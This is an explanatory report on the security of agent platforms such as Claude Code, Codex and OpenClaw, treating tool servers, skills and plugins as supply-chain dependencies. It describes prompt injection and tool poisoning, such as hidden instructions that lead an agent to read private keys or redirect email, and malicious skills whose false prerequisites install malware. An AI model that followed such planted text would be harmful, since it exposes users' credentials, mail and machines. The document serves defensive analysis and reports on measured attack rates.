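# Agent platforms as a software supply-chain problem: bundled tools, sandboxes and vulnerability disclosure

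## What an agent platform is and what it ships with

An agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, credentials and settings, and carries out the actions the model chooses. If a user asks why a test fails, an agent platform can run the test, open the files involved, change one of them and run the test again, all on the user's computer and with the user's access, whereas a chatbot can only reply with text. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code; OpenAI's Codex; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; and OpenClaw, a free and open-source assistant that people instruct through messaging services such as Telegram and Signal.

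The vendor writes an agent platform's core program, other companies and volunteers write many of the tools that users add, and the model writes individual commands as it works. Ordinary applications also contain code from strangers, and much of the vocabulary and practice that software engineers have developed for dealing with it, known as supply-chain security, also applies to agent platforms. The main complication is that on an agent platform, ordinary text written by a stranger can have the effect of code.

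### The parts of a platform

The language model takes in text and produces text. In Codex, it normally runs on OpenAI's servers, and the program on the user's machine sends it a web request at each step, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. A model-directed action is an operation on a computer or service that the model selects and the platform executes.

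The agent runtime is the platform's own code between the model and the computer. Anthropic and OpenAI both call it a "harness". *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a skill loader, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. The paper studies agents that run on the user's own machine, with OpenClaw as the main case. In these agents, every component has the full privileges of the person who launched the program, and nothing inside the runtime limits the damage from a fault in one of them.

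Agent platforms ship with built-in tools. Claude Code has tools for running shell commands, editing files and searching the web, among others. Codex has a shell tool, a planning tool and web search, which OpenAI's service provides. The shell matters most because the agent can use it to reach almost everything else. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run. The list of tools varies with the operating system. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves two dedicated file-search tools out of the default set, and the model searches through the shell instead, so a permission rule that names those two tools would not match the searches.

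A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for such connections. It may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. When the platform connects, the server returns a description of each tool in ordinary language and the format for calling it, which the platform passes to the model. Whoever writes a tool server therefore supplies text for the prompt as well as code.

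A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by a body in ordinary prose. The model receives the description at the start of a session and the body only when the skill is used. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF skill with instructions to run an extraction script from the same package.

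Plugins, the largest unit, are installable packages that can combine skills, tool servers, commands and hooks. A hook is a command that the runtime executes automatically at a set point, such as after every file edit, without a decision by the model.

Claude Code finds plugins through marketplaces, which list plugins and where to fetch each one. It adds Anthropic's official marketplace the first time a user starts an interactive terminal session, unless an organisation's policy blocks it, and users can add others. Anthropic warns that plugins from any marketplace can run code with the user's privileges. OpenAI runs one public directory for both ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, the directory does not accept plugins with hooks, and users have to install those plugins by hand in the desktop application. Claude Code's marketplaces have no general ban on plugins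 with hooks.

The same package can serve several platforms. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex have adopted the skill format Anthropic designed. OpenAI distributes a developer plugin in versions for Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. All three versions contain the same portable skills and documentation server, and the Codex version also includes a connector specific to Codex. A mistake in a shared skill could therefore reach users of all three products.

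Finally, an agent platform has access to stored credentials, such as the keys, passwords and access tokens that let it act on the user's behalf. A coding agent may be able to publish to a company's code repository, and an OpenClaw installation may have access to its owner's email, calendar and messages. Plugin manifests in OpenAI's format describe how to log in to a service but do not contain the credentials. The platform or the user holds those, and whatever the platform runs can reach them.

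### From a request to a command

Bolin follows one harmless request through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before the request reaches the model, the runtime adds other text around it. The resulting prompt contains the following, roughly in this order:

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- |
| System message | OpenAI, on its servers |
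| Definitions of the available tools | OpenAI for built-in tools; the server's author for tools from an MCP server |
| Base instructions for the model | OpenAI, in a file that ships with Codex, unless the user substitutes another |
| Description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission | OpenAI, from templates that ship with Codex |
| Extra developer instructions (optional) | The user, in a settings file |
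| User instructions (optional) | The user or the project's maintainers, across several sources |
| Current folder and type of shell | The runtime, from the state of the machine |
| The request itself | The user |

In Bolin's example, the model then replies with some reasoning and a request to call the shell tool. The request specifies the command to run and the folder to run it in. The model generated this command from the prompt, and running it would print the README.

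Next, OpenAI's runtime parses the reply as it streams in, recognises the second part as a tool call and extracts the command. Zhang and colleagues treat this step as a trust boundary because the model's output now becomes input to a program.

A permission check should come before execution. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network, processes and credentials a program can reach. It also tells the model when to ask the user first. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

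Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands, so it can normally display a README without asking. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking anyone. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic wrote the permission checks and the classifier, and the user or an employer may have added rules.

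Once the call passes, the tool runs. The program that prints the README came with the operating system. If the call had been to run the project's tests, the code would have come from the project's developers and from every library the tests load.

The runtime then appends the README's text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which can now decide what to edit. The newest text in the prompt comes from whoever last changed the README, who may be a stranger to both the user and OpenAI. The cycle repeats, in principle hundreds of times for a single request, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

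### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose the README had contained a sentence telling AI agents to upload the project's settings file to an outside address. The README was only material for the diagram the user asked for, but the model might follow the sentence anyway. Security writers call this indirect injection, because the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it instead of talking to the model directly.

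The weakness comes from how models take in text. Before the model processes a prompt, the service converts all of it, including the user's request, the vendor's rules and the contents of the README, into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. Codex attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. But the model has to apply that weighting itself as it interprets the text, and no separate mechanism prevents it from acting on an instruction in the wrong place, such as the README.

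Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could change the command that a database executed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advised developers to focus on reducing its likelihood and the damage it causes.

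The possible damage depends on the tools and memory the platform gives the model. A model without tools can at worst produce a misleading answer, whereas one with a shell can be steered into running commands. Memory makes the effect last longer. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of each session, and Zhang and colleagues list contaminated memory among the ways outside text can influence an agent later on.

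Li and colleagues argue that the problem is harder with skills because a skill file consists entirely of instructions. A filter can look for commands in a document that should contain only data, but users install a skill for the commands it contains.

### How third-party tools became common

ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, was the first widely used extension system for a chatbot and was more restrictive than those that followed. It let the model send requests of a fixed form to a plugin author's server. No plugin code ran on the user's machine, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Li and colleagues attribute its failure to low adoption, because writing a plugin took programming skill and the format could not express a procedure with many steps.

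Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to reduce the number of connectors needed between applications and tools. Connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate connectors, but with a common protocol, each application and tool needs to support only that protocol. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The protocol is still changing, and a major revision in July 2026 was not fully compatible with older software.

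MCP removed two of the earlier restrictions. Tool servers may run locally with the user's access, and nobody has to review them before installation. Anthropic's skill format, released in October 2025, went further by letting anyone who can write instructions publish a capability. The format became an open standard that December, and community marketplaces now list hundreds of thousands of skills.

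Li and colleagues see this history as one in which constraints were given up for flexibility. That seems right about the formats, but the danger of a given skill also depends on where it runs. As they note, the same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and with full local privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code now also offers isolation modes.

OpenClaw brought agents of this type to people who were not professional programmers. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay in November 2025, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, shortly after Anthropic complained about an earlier name. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, which measure interest rather than use. That month Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in government agencies and state-run enterprises. By then, Steinberger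 had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project.

### The vocabulary of the software supply chain

A software supply chain consists of the people who write the software, the outside components they build on, the systems that assemble it and the registries that distribute it. Two things can go wrong with a component along the way.

A compromised component is one that someone has made malicious, either by publishing it that way or by taking over a legitimate one. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign to steal users' credentials that involved at least 1,184 skills in one community marketplace. A vulnerable component is faulty by accident. An example is mcp-remote, a small program that connects agent platforms to remote tool servers. In July 2025 JFrog, which sells software supply-chain security products, disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote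 that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine.

Users of mcp-remote could fix the flaw by installing version 0.1.16. But when a component has been compromised, an update may have delivered the harm, and the user has to remove the component and replace any credentials it could have reached.

Security teams describe such flaws with a few standard labels. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, assigned under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme; the flaw in mcp-remote is CVE-2025-6514. An advisory is a published notice that names a vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a severity scale from 0 to 10, on which this flaw scored 9.6, or critical. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CWE-94 covers programs that let outside input become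 executable code, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a runtime would fall into this class if its parser evaluated an argument from the model as code.

The same researchers collected 446 published advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone. That number reflects how closely people have examined a popular project as well as how many faults it had. Many of the faults are familiar types, such as file paths that lead outside the permitted folder or missing checks on who is making a request. Zhang and colleagues say these faults differ from those in ordinary programs because of the authority behind the faulty code. The runtime already has access to the shell, the files and the stored credentials, so one missing check can let untrusted input directly trigger a privileged action.

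## Why tools, skills and plugins count as software dependencies

A dependency is a component that a piece of software uses but someone else maintains. A booking website may depend on a library that handles dates, and that library may depend on another that handles time zones. The date library is a direct dependency of the website, and the time-zone library is a transitive dependency, which the website's developers may never have heard of. A fault or a malicious change in either library can alter what the website does.

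Tool servers, skills and plugins fit this definition because agent platforms use them and outsiders maintain most of them. They differ from older dependencies in ways that matter for security. The table below compares a tool server and a skill with two more familiar components. It builds on a comparison in *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026).

| | Code library | Browser extension | Tool server | Skill |
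| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it takes effect | On installation, or when a program loads it | When the browser starts or opens a page | Descriptions on connection; code when the model calls a tool | Description at the start of a session; instructions when the model selects the skill |
| Whose authority it uses | The program's, usually the user's full account | The permissions the user granted, inside the browser's sandbox | The user's account if it runs locally, plus any credentials it holds | The agent's, often the user's full account |
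| Who reviews it before publication | Usually nobody | The extension store, to a moderate degree | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, on community registries |
| Whether a code scanner can read it | Yes | Yes | The code of a local server, but not that of a remote one | Only the scripts, if there are any |

Plugins have no column of their own because a plugin is a bundle of other components. Its skills and tool servers behave like any others, and its hooks are ordinary code.

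Skills differ most from libraries in the bottom row. A code scanner looks for dangerous code, such as a line that downloads and runs a program. Of the 31,132 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed, 88.5% contained no scripts. A conventional scanner would have had no code to check in those skills, although each one could still direct an agent's actions.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating these components as a supply-chain risk rests on four claims:

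1. A component's text steers the model once the platform has loaded it.
2. Models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
3. The component acts with the user's authority.
4. Registries do not review everything they list.

If all four claims are true, installing a component lets its author direct actions on the user's computer through prose as well as code, possibly without anyone having checked either. The claims about authority and registries also apply to ordinary code libraries, but those about text are specific to language models and need the most evidence.

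### Text that steers the model

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. The model receives these instructions when it connects, before it calls any tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) describes a tool disguised as a security check. Its description contains a false rule about file operations, and a model that follows the rule will open the user's private login key when the user only asked it to create a file.

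In this example the poisoned tool never runs. The model reads the key with a legitimate file tool that the user already trusts. Someone who watched only the poisoned tool would therefore see no activity.

Poisoning also allows one tool server to interfere with another. When a user connects several servers, the platform puts all their tool descriptions in the same prompt, where they all affect how the model plans a step. In another MCPTox example, one tool's description changes the recipient of an email that the model sends with a different tool. The user did ask for an email and the email tool works correctly, but the message goes to the wrong address.

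*MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on MCP and where to defend against them, lists two milder forms of interference. In preference manipulation, a tool's description is so favorable that the model chooses the tool over safer alternatives. In name squatting, a malicious server registers a tool under a trusted tool's name or one easily confused with it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds a case in which both tools are legitimate. A weather service returns text that contains a malicious instruction, and a file tool then writes the text to disk. Reviewing either tool separately would not reveal the problem.

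One could object that text in a prompt does not necessarily influence the model. A prompt may contain dozens of tool descriptions, most of them irrelevant to the task, and a model has to ignore most of what it reads. Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which the attack arrives in a tool's output, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning mode on and 0.0% with it off. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool's output has more influence because it is the newest text in the prompt, whereas a description is one fixed entry among many.

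But the same model followed 41.8% of attacks written specifically for tool descriptions when reasoning was on, and 14.0% when it was off. Attacks through a tool's description are less effective than attacks through its output, but they can still work. The objection has little force for skills, because a platform loads the body of a skill so that the model will follow it.

### How often models follow hidden instructions

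MCPTox is the main controlled experiment on tool poisoning from the protocol's first year. Wang and colleagues took 45 real tool servers with a total of 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, which they drafted with language models and checked by hand. In each case, the researchers gave the model a harmless user request, the descriptions of the server's legitimate tools and a poisoned tool description, and recorded which tool it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the harmful action.

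They tested 20 model configurations. The average success rate was 36.5%, but the range was very wide, as this selection shows:

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 34.3% |
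| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14b, reasoning off | Alibaba | 5.1% |

Attacks that changed one detail of a requested action, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. Models almost never recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction.

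Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. In support of this, all four sizes of Qwen3 were more vulnerable with reasoning switched on. But larger models were not always more vulnerable. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was safer than the 8-billion version, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did much better than GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

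MCPTox measured these rates without a platform's protections, recording the calls that a model tried to make with no permission check between the model and the action. It also covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and developers have since had more than a year to train against this kind of attack. Its percentages are therefore a historical baseline and cannot be used as rates for models released in 2026.

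The more recent *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) focuses on improving the tool server. It combines three scenarios, three families of attack (including tool poisoning) and twelve attack templates, for 2,592 attempted runs across four models. Each server has a careless version with common developer mistakes, such as descriptions that contain rules for the model and sensitive parameters that the server does not check, and a hardened version with neutral descriptions, allowlists and server-side checks. The difference in attack success between the two versions measures how much a server's developer can do without any change to the model. The detailed analyses mostly use GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so they also provide little evidence about newer models.

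*MalSkillBench* by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provides more recent evidence, for skills instead of tool descriptions. An automated pipeline wrote malicious skills, and a real coding agent loaded each one inside an isolated container while monitoring software recorded what happened. A skill entered the benchmark only if the harmful behaviour occurred, which it did for 94.5% of the attacks that relied on malicious code and 75.8% of those that relied on malicious instructions to the agent. The pipeline sent failed skills back for revision, so 75.8% is closer to the share of attacks that someone could make work than to the chance that a given attack succeeds. The result still shows that the text of a skill could steer coding agents in 2026, although attacks that used text worked less reliably than those that used code.

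The second premise claims only that models do not *reliably* separate instructions from data, so a low failure rate does not contradict it. The best objection is that the weakness is temporary, since models improve quickly and a developer who can reduce the attack success rate from 70% to 1% has removed most of the danger for an individual user. But at a rate of 1%, a poisoned registry tool with 10,000 users would still succeed against about 100 of them if each user gave it one opportunity, and publishing it takes the attacker the same effort as before.

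Better separation of instructions from data would also protect less against malicious skills than against other malicious text because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a skill consists of instructions. A model could follow a malicious skill without mistaking data for instructions.

### Whose authority the component uses

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the local user, with little scrutiny. To demonstrate the risk, in December 2025 researchers at Cato CTRL, the research group of a network security company, built a skill described as a GIF creator that downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware when used. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, a user who approves a skill gives it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further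 prompts. They call the difference between what users think they approve and what the skill can do the "consent gap".

The third premise holds by default but not by necessity, because critics can fairly object that it describes a bad configuration rather than a property of the components. A remote tool server cannot read the files on the user's computer. A platform may run scripts in a sandbox or ask the user before each command, and an employer may refuse to connect an agent to anything valuable.

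Limiting a component's own permissions is not enough, though. In MCPTox, the poisoned tool needed no privileges because the model carried out the harmful action with other tools. A weather server with no file access can still send text to an agent that has access to every file. A user who adds a harmless-looking server is therefore trusting its author with everything the agent can use in that session.

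### What registries review

The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com build their catalogues by automatically indexing public GitHub repositories. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the two in January 2026, including 73,193 from skillsmp.com, and found that neither registry had a central vetting process. Growth has made manual review harder since then. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that skillsmp.com listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026.

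Defenders of open registries can point out that developers rely on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code, even though neither reviews every package before publication. Registry maintainers also act on reports. They removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. Some catalogues set conditions for entry, such as OpenAI's directory, which excludes plugins with hooks.

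Removing a skill after a report protects only people who have not yet installed it, because removal does not delete copies on users' computers or in other repositories. Review before publication is also limited, because a tool server can change its behaviour after users have come to trust it, which *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) and other work call a "rug pull". The fourth premise is the easiest to establish but the least distinctive, since it shows that agent registries, which are at an earlier stage of development, have the same gap as package registries.

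### Two incidents

The npm package postmark-mcp was a tool server that let agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Earlier versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025 a new version began adding an outsider as a hidden recipient of every outgoing email. Jia and colleagues cite an account of the case by Snyk, which sells tools for finding vulnerable and malicious components.

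Users had given the server permission to send their email, and its code used that permission to add a recipient they had not intended. The attack did not involve prompt injection. Users had to remove the package, replace its credentials and consider what the copied messages contained. One of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, named "email", used the same technique to secretly copy every message to an attacker.

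In their June 2026 snapshot, Jia and colleagues found a skill called aegis-research-lab that still referred to the malicious server postmark-mcp after the incident. Other skills in the same repository depended on aegis-research-lab and so inherited the reference without naming the server.

In the second incident, in early 2026, attackers uploaded large numbers of skills that looked like useful add-ons to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. Many had a prerequisites section that falsely claimed the skill needed a helper program from an outside website. The program was malware. One skill, for example, posed as a Google Workspace integration and directed the agent to install a program named to look like part of OpenClaw. The attack relied on an agent or a user treating the setup instructions as routine, not on a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

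Security companies have published very different counts of malicious skills on ClawHub. Antiy attributed 1,184 to one coordinated campaign, a figure Li and colleagues also cite. Koi announced 341. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, according to Guo and colleagues. These companies sell security products, and they examined the registry at different times using different definitions. Guo and colleagues also note that Snyk and Antiy have not released the samples behind their counts. It seems well established that attackers ran a large campaign on ClawHub, but its exact size remains uncertain.

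Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms. They found that 86.3% contained a false prerequisite like those attackers used on ClawHub. Most of the skills belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, and two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

Jia and colleagues found copies of two skills, clawhub1 and clawbhub, in an unrelated GitHub repository after security researchers had reported the skills as malicious. Other skills in that repository could still load the copies. Jia and colleagues reported them to the repository's developers.

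### The case that this is an old problem

Both incidents can be explained without mentioning language models. In each, a stranger published a package with a misleading name or a hidden function, people installed it, and it stole something. On this view, agents add new file formats to an existing problem, and the remedies developed for npm and PyPI should work here too.

Much of the evidence supports treating skills as software dependencies. Guo and colleagues compared a malicious skill called math-calculator with an older malicious package on PyPI. The harmful code in both gave an outsider control of the machine, and it was functionally identical except for the attacker's address. They conclude that attackers are mostly repackaging existing malware as skills. They also describe prompt injection as nearly absent from their collection. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged prompt injection in only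 0.7% of skills, although they add that such text is hard to detect.

An attack written in prose does not necessarily target the model's judgement. Instructions to fetch and run a program, for example, are a conventional attack written in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 separate harmful features in the 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files, compared with 8.5% in executable code. But only 33.1% of the features fell into categories such as overriding the user's instructions or manipulating the agent's behaviour.

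The boundary between prompt injection and dependency impersonation is not sharp, and the counts depend on where researchers draw it. Guo and colleagues use the false Google Workspace skill as an example of prompt injection, since its text leads an agent to install malware. But when they say that prompt injection hardly occurs in practice, they count the same kind of false prerequisite as dependency impersonation. If they counted every false prerequisite addressed to an agent as prompt injection, prompt injection would be the most common attack in their collection.

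The old view describes attackers' goals and behaviour so far well, but it is less useful for choosing defences, because tools for code packages cannot detect much of what a skill contains. Jia and colleagues tested five programs that produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. On 500 hand-annotated skills, none could identify dependencies on other skills or on outside services. Even for ordinary code packages, the best program found only 56% of the dependencies, and 40% of what it reported was wrong. These programs are designed to read a standard list, but a skill's installation instructions may appear in a sentence, an example or a script.

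Package security seems to be the right starting point for agent components, but it does not cover all of them. Practices such as removing malicious packages and recording versions carry over, but judging whether a paragraph of English is a reasonable instruction is a new task.

### Malicious, vulnerable and over-privileged components

A component can be malicious, like postmark-mcp, or vulnerable, like mcp-remote in the previous section. It can also be over-privileged, like a formatting tool with access to the whole disk, meaning that it works as described but can reach more than it needs. In that case the user should reduce its permissions.

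Excessive permissions are a poor sign that a skill is malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in malicious skills, and only 4 were excessive permissions. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 1,218 skills by category and found that 94 asked for excessive permissions, though most skills in the sample had not been shown to be malicious. Malicious skills usually don't need to request more permissions, because by default they already have those of the user's full account.

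Automated scanners often report all three types under one heading. By itself, a hit shows only that some text or code matched a rule, not that the code ever runs, that an outsider could exploit it or that anyone meant harm. Code that reads an access token from the computer's settings may be stealing the token or logging in to the service the user asked for. Researchers have to run the component, read it or do both to find out.

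The publicity around ClawHub shows how the distinction can be lost. The title of Snyk's report, as Jia and colleagues cite it, gives a figure of 1,467 malicious payloads, about 20 times the 76 that Guo and colleagues say Snyk confirmed. The larger figure equals 37% of the skills in the sample, which would mean that more than a third of ClawHub's catalogue is malware.

### What the surveys measured

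The most widely cited figure for skills comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which flagged 26.1% of the skills it analysed as having a problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, near-empty files and skills in languages other than English. Pattern-matching rules and text classifiers selected 12,847 candidates, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged each one. This process flagged 8,126 skills. Two researchers tested it by labelling 200 skills by hand. It was right in 86.7% of the cases it flagged and caught 82.5% of the skills with a problem.

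About half of the 26.1%, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity patterns, such as excessive permissions or a failure to specify which version of a library to install. Another 8.1% had patterns of unclear intent, and the remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns that the researchers regard as strong signs of malice. But when they manually reviewed the 87 skills with the highest risk, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Security tools caused many false alarms, because a program for testing defences has to do some of the things an attacker would do. About two-thirds of the 60 flagged security skills they reviewed behaved like legitimate tools.

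*Do Not Mention This to the User*, by an overlapping team using the same two registries a month later, offers a stricter measure. A scan of 98,380 skills produced 4,287 candidates. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait and recorded its network traffic, file access and commands. These runs showed suspicious activity in 762 cases. Two researchers then examined each case and confirmed 157 malicious skills, which is 3.7% of the candidates and 0.16% of all the skills scanned.

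The 157 are a minimum. Each test lasted no more than a minute, so it could miss an attack that waits longer or needs a particular trigger. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks. If that rate applied to all 4,130, there would be nearly 80 more. The true number could be higher, because most of the re-examined skills contained code that had not activated during the test. Even then, the share of skills with confirmed malicious behaviour would be far below 26.1%. That share also counts every skill equally, regardless of popularity, so it doesn't measure how likely a user is to encounter a malicious one.

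The standard reference on tool servers is *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from an official collection and 1,556 from elsewhere on GitHub. SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner, reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, most often exposed credentials. A scanner designed for MCP reported tool poisoning in 5.5%. These percentages don't show how many servers have harmed anyone or how many had malicious authors.

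The 7.2% is not obviously alarming for new software. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research that found security vulnerabilities in at least 46% of Python packages, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Their more useful finding is that the two scanners detected different problems. Only three of the eight vulnerability types SonarQube found overlapped with those known from other software, and ordinary code scans do not look for tool poisoning.

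Later studies of tool servers come closer to counting confirmed faults. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from public vulnerability records, advisories and developers' issue reports. *Exposed by Design* (2026) identified 640 live servers that anyone could reach over the internet and fully tested 414 of them. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 68 received advisories on GitHub. An advisory is much better evidence than a scanner hit, because someone has described a specific fault in a specific product. But neither sample can be used to estimate a rate for all tool servers, because the first includes only servers with known vulnerabilities and the second only servers exposed to the internet.

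These surveys all examine components one at a time, whereas Jia and colleagues studied what each skill depends on. They downloaded 1,434,046 skills from the skillsmp.com listing of June 2026 and built a program to extract dependencies from the skills' metadata, instructions and scripts. On their 500 hand-annotated skills, the program found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct. In the full collection, 36.6% of skills directly depended on something else, with 22.3% using an outside service such as a tool server, 15.5% a code package and 8.9% another skill. Only 1.4% had a metadata field for declaring dependencies.

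Only a few skills bring in many other components. A skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declares no code packages and depends directly on just three other skills, but through them it reaches 1,938 components, including 1,754 code packages. Across the collection, skills inherited more than 70% of their npm and PyPI packages through other skills rather than declaring them directly. Someone who carefully reads a skill's own file before installing it may therefore miss most of the code it can introduce.

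The researchers also searched these networks for components with known security problems. One was axios, a popular JavaScript library that attackers had compromised. 3,413 skills depended on it, 98% of them only indirectly, through other components. Jia and colleagues treat such matches as reasons for an audit, not as confirmed vulnerabilities, because a link to axios does not show that anyone installed the compromised release. When they inspected cases by hand, they found installation instructions that did not specify a version, so a user could not tell from the skill's text alone which release of axios the agent would install.

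## Knowing which version is running: pinning, ownership and updates

When installation instructions leave out the version, the usual remedy is pinning, which fixes a component to one exact version, typically by a cryptographic hash. But a pin only determines which version to install. Someone who adds a tool server may also want to know who published it, whether the package matches the source code that reviewers read, and whether a later update has changed what it does.

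### Four kinds of assurance

Identity is assurance about who published a component. Integrity is assurance that the installed bytes are exactly the expected ones. Provenance links a package to the source code and build process that produced it. Continued consent means that the user has approved the behaviour of the version now running, not just an earlier one.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash. A user who knows the right hash can therefore check whether a copy from an untrusted source matches the original. The hash does not show who wrote the file or whether it is safe.

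A publisher digitally signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. It identifies the publisher only if the user can reliably link the public key to a person or company and nobody else has obtained the private key.

A build attestation is a signed statement, usually from an automated build service, that a package with a certain hash was built from a certain version of the source code. A package manager writes a lockfile when it works out which components a program needs. The lockfile records the exact version of each component, including transitive dependencies, and usually its hash. Later installations use the recorded versions instead of choosing again.

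| | Identity | Integrity | Provenance | Continued consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | No | Yes, if the installer compares it | No | No |
| Signature | Only if the key reliably belongs to the publisher | Yes | No | No |
| Build attestation | Names the build service and the source repository, not the people behind them | Yes, for the package it covers | Yes | No |
| Lockfile | No | Yes, if it includes hashes | No | In part, because it prevents silent updates |

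The email server postmark-mcp became malicious in a later version. A lockfile that pinned an earlier version would have kept the bad release out until someone updated the lockfile. But a signature or attestation might not have helped, because both would have been valid if the usual publisher had built the new version from the usual repository.

A pin can also fix the wrong code in place. Most plugins and skills come from Git repositories, which store a project's history as snapshots called commits. Each commit has its own hash, so a hash is a natural way to pin one. But unicrons.cloud (2026), a software-security blog, points out that anyone can enter any author name on a commit. In an attack on the vulnerability scanner Trivy, a commit that looked like a few harmless visual changes carried the name of the chief executive of Vercel, a cloud company. The commit did not belong to any branch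 of the repository, and GitHub showed only a discreet warning about this. A user who pinned its hash would have received exactly that code, with no assurance about who wrote it or whether the project's maintainers had accepted it. Signing commits helps verify the author's name, but only if someone checks the signatures.

### Rug pulls and remote tool servers

The security company Zenity Labs found a campaign of rug pulls on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. In a rug pull, a component turns harmful after users have come to trust it. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under lookalike names. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions to collect login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs,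 but that figure counts installations rather than people, and Zenity could not say how many users lost data. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they knew about, but users still had to delete their own copies.

Pinning protects users from this kind of rug pull if they pinned a harmless version and stay on it, but it doesn't protect someone who first installs the skill after the change.

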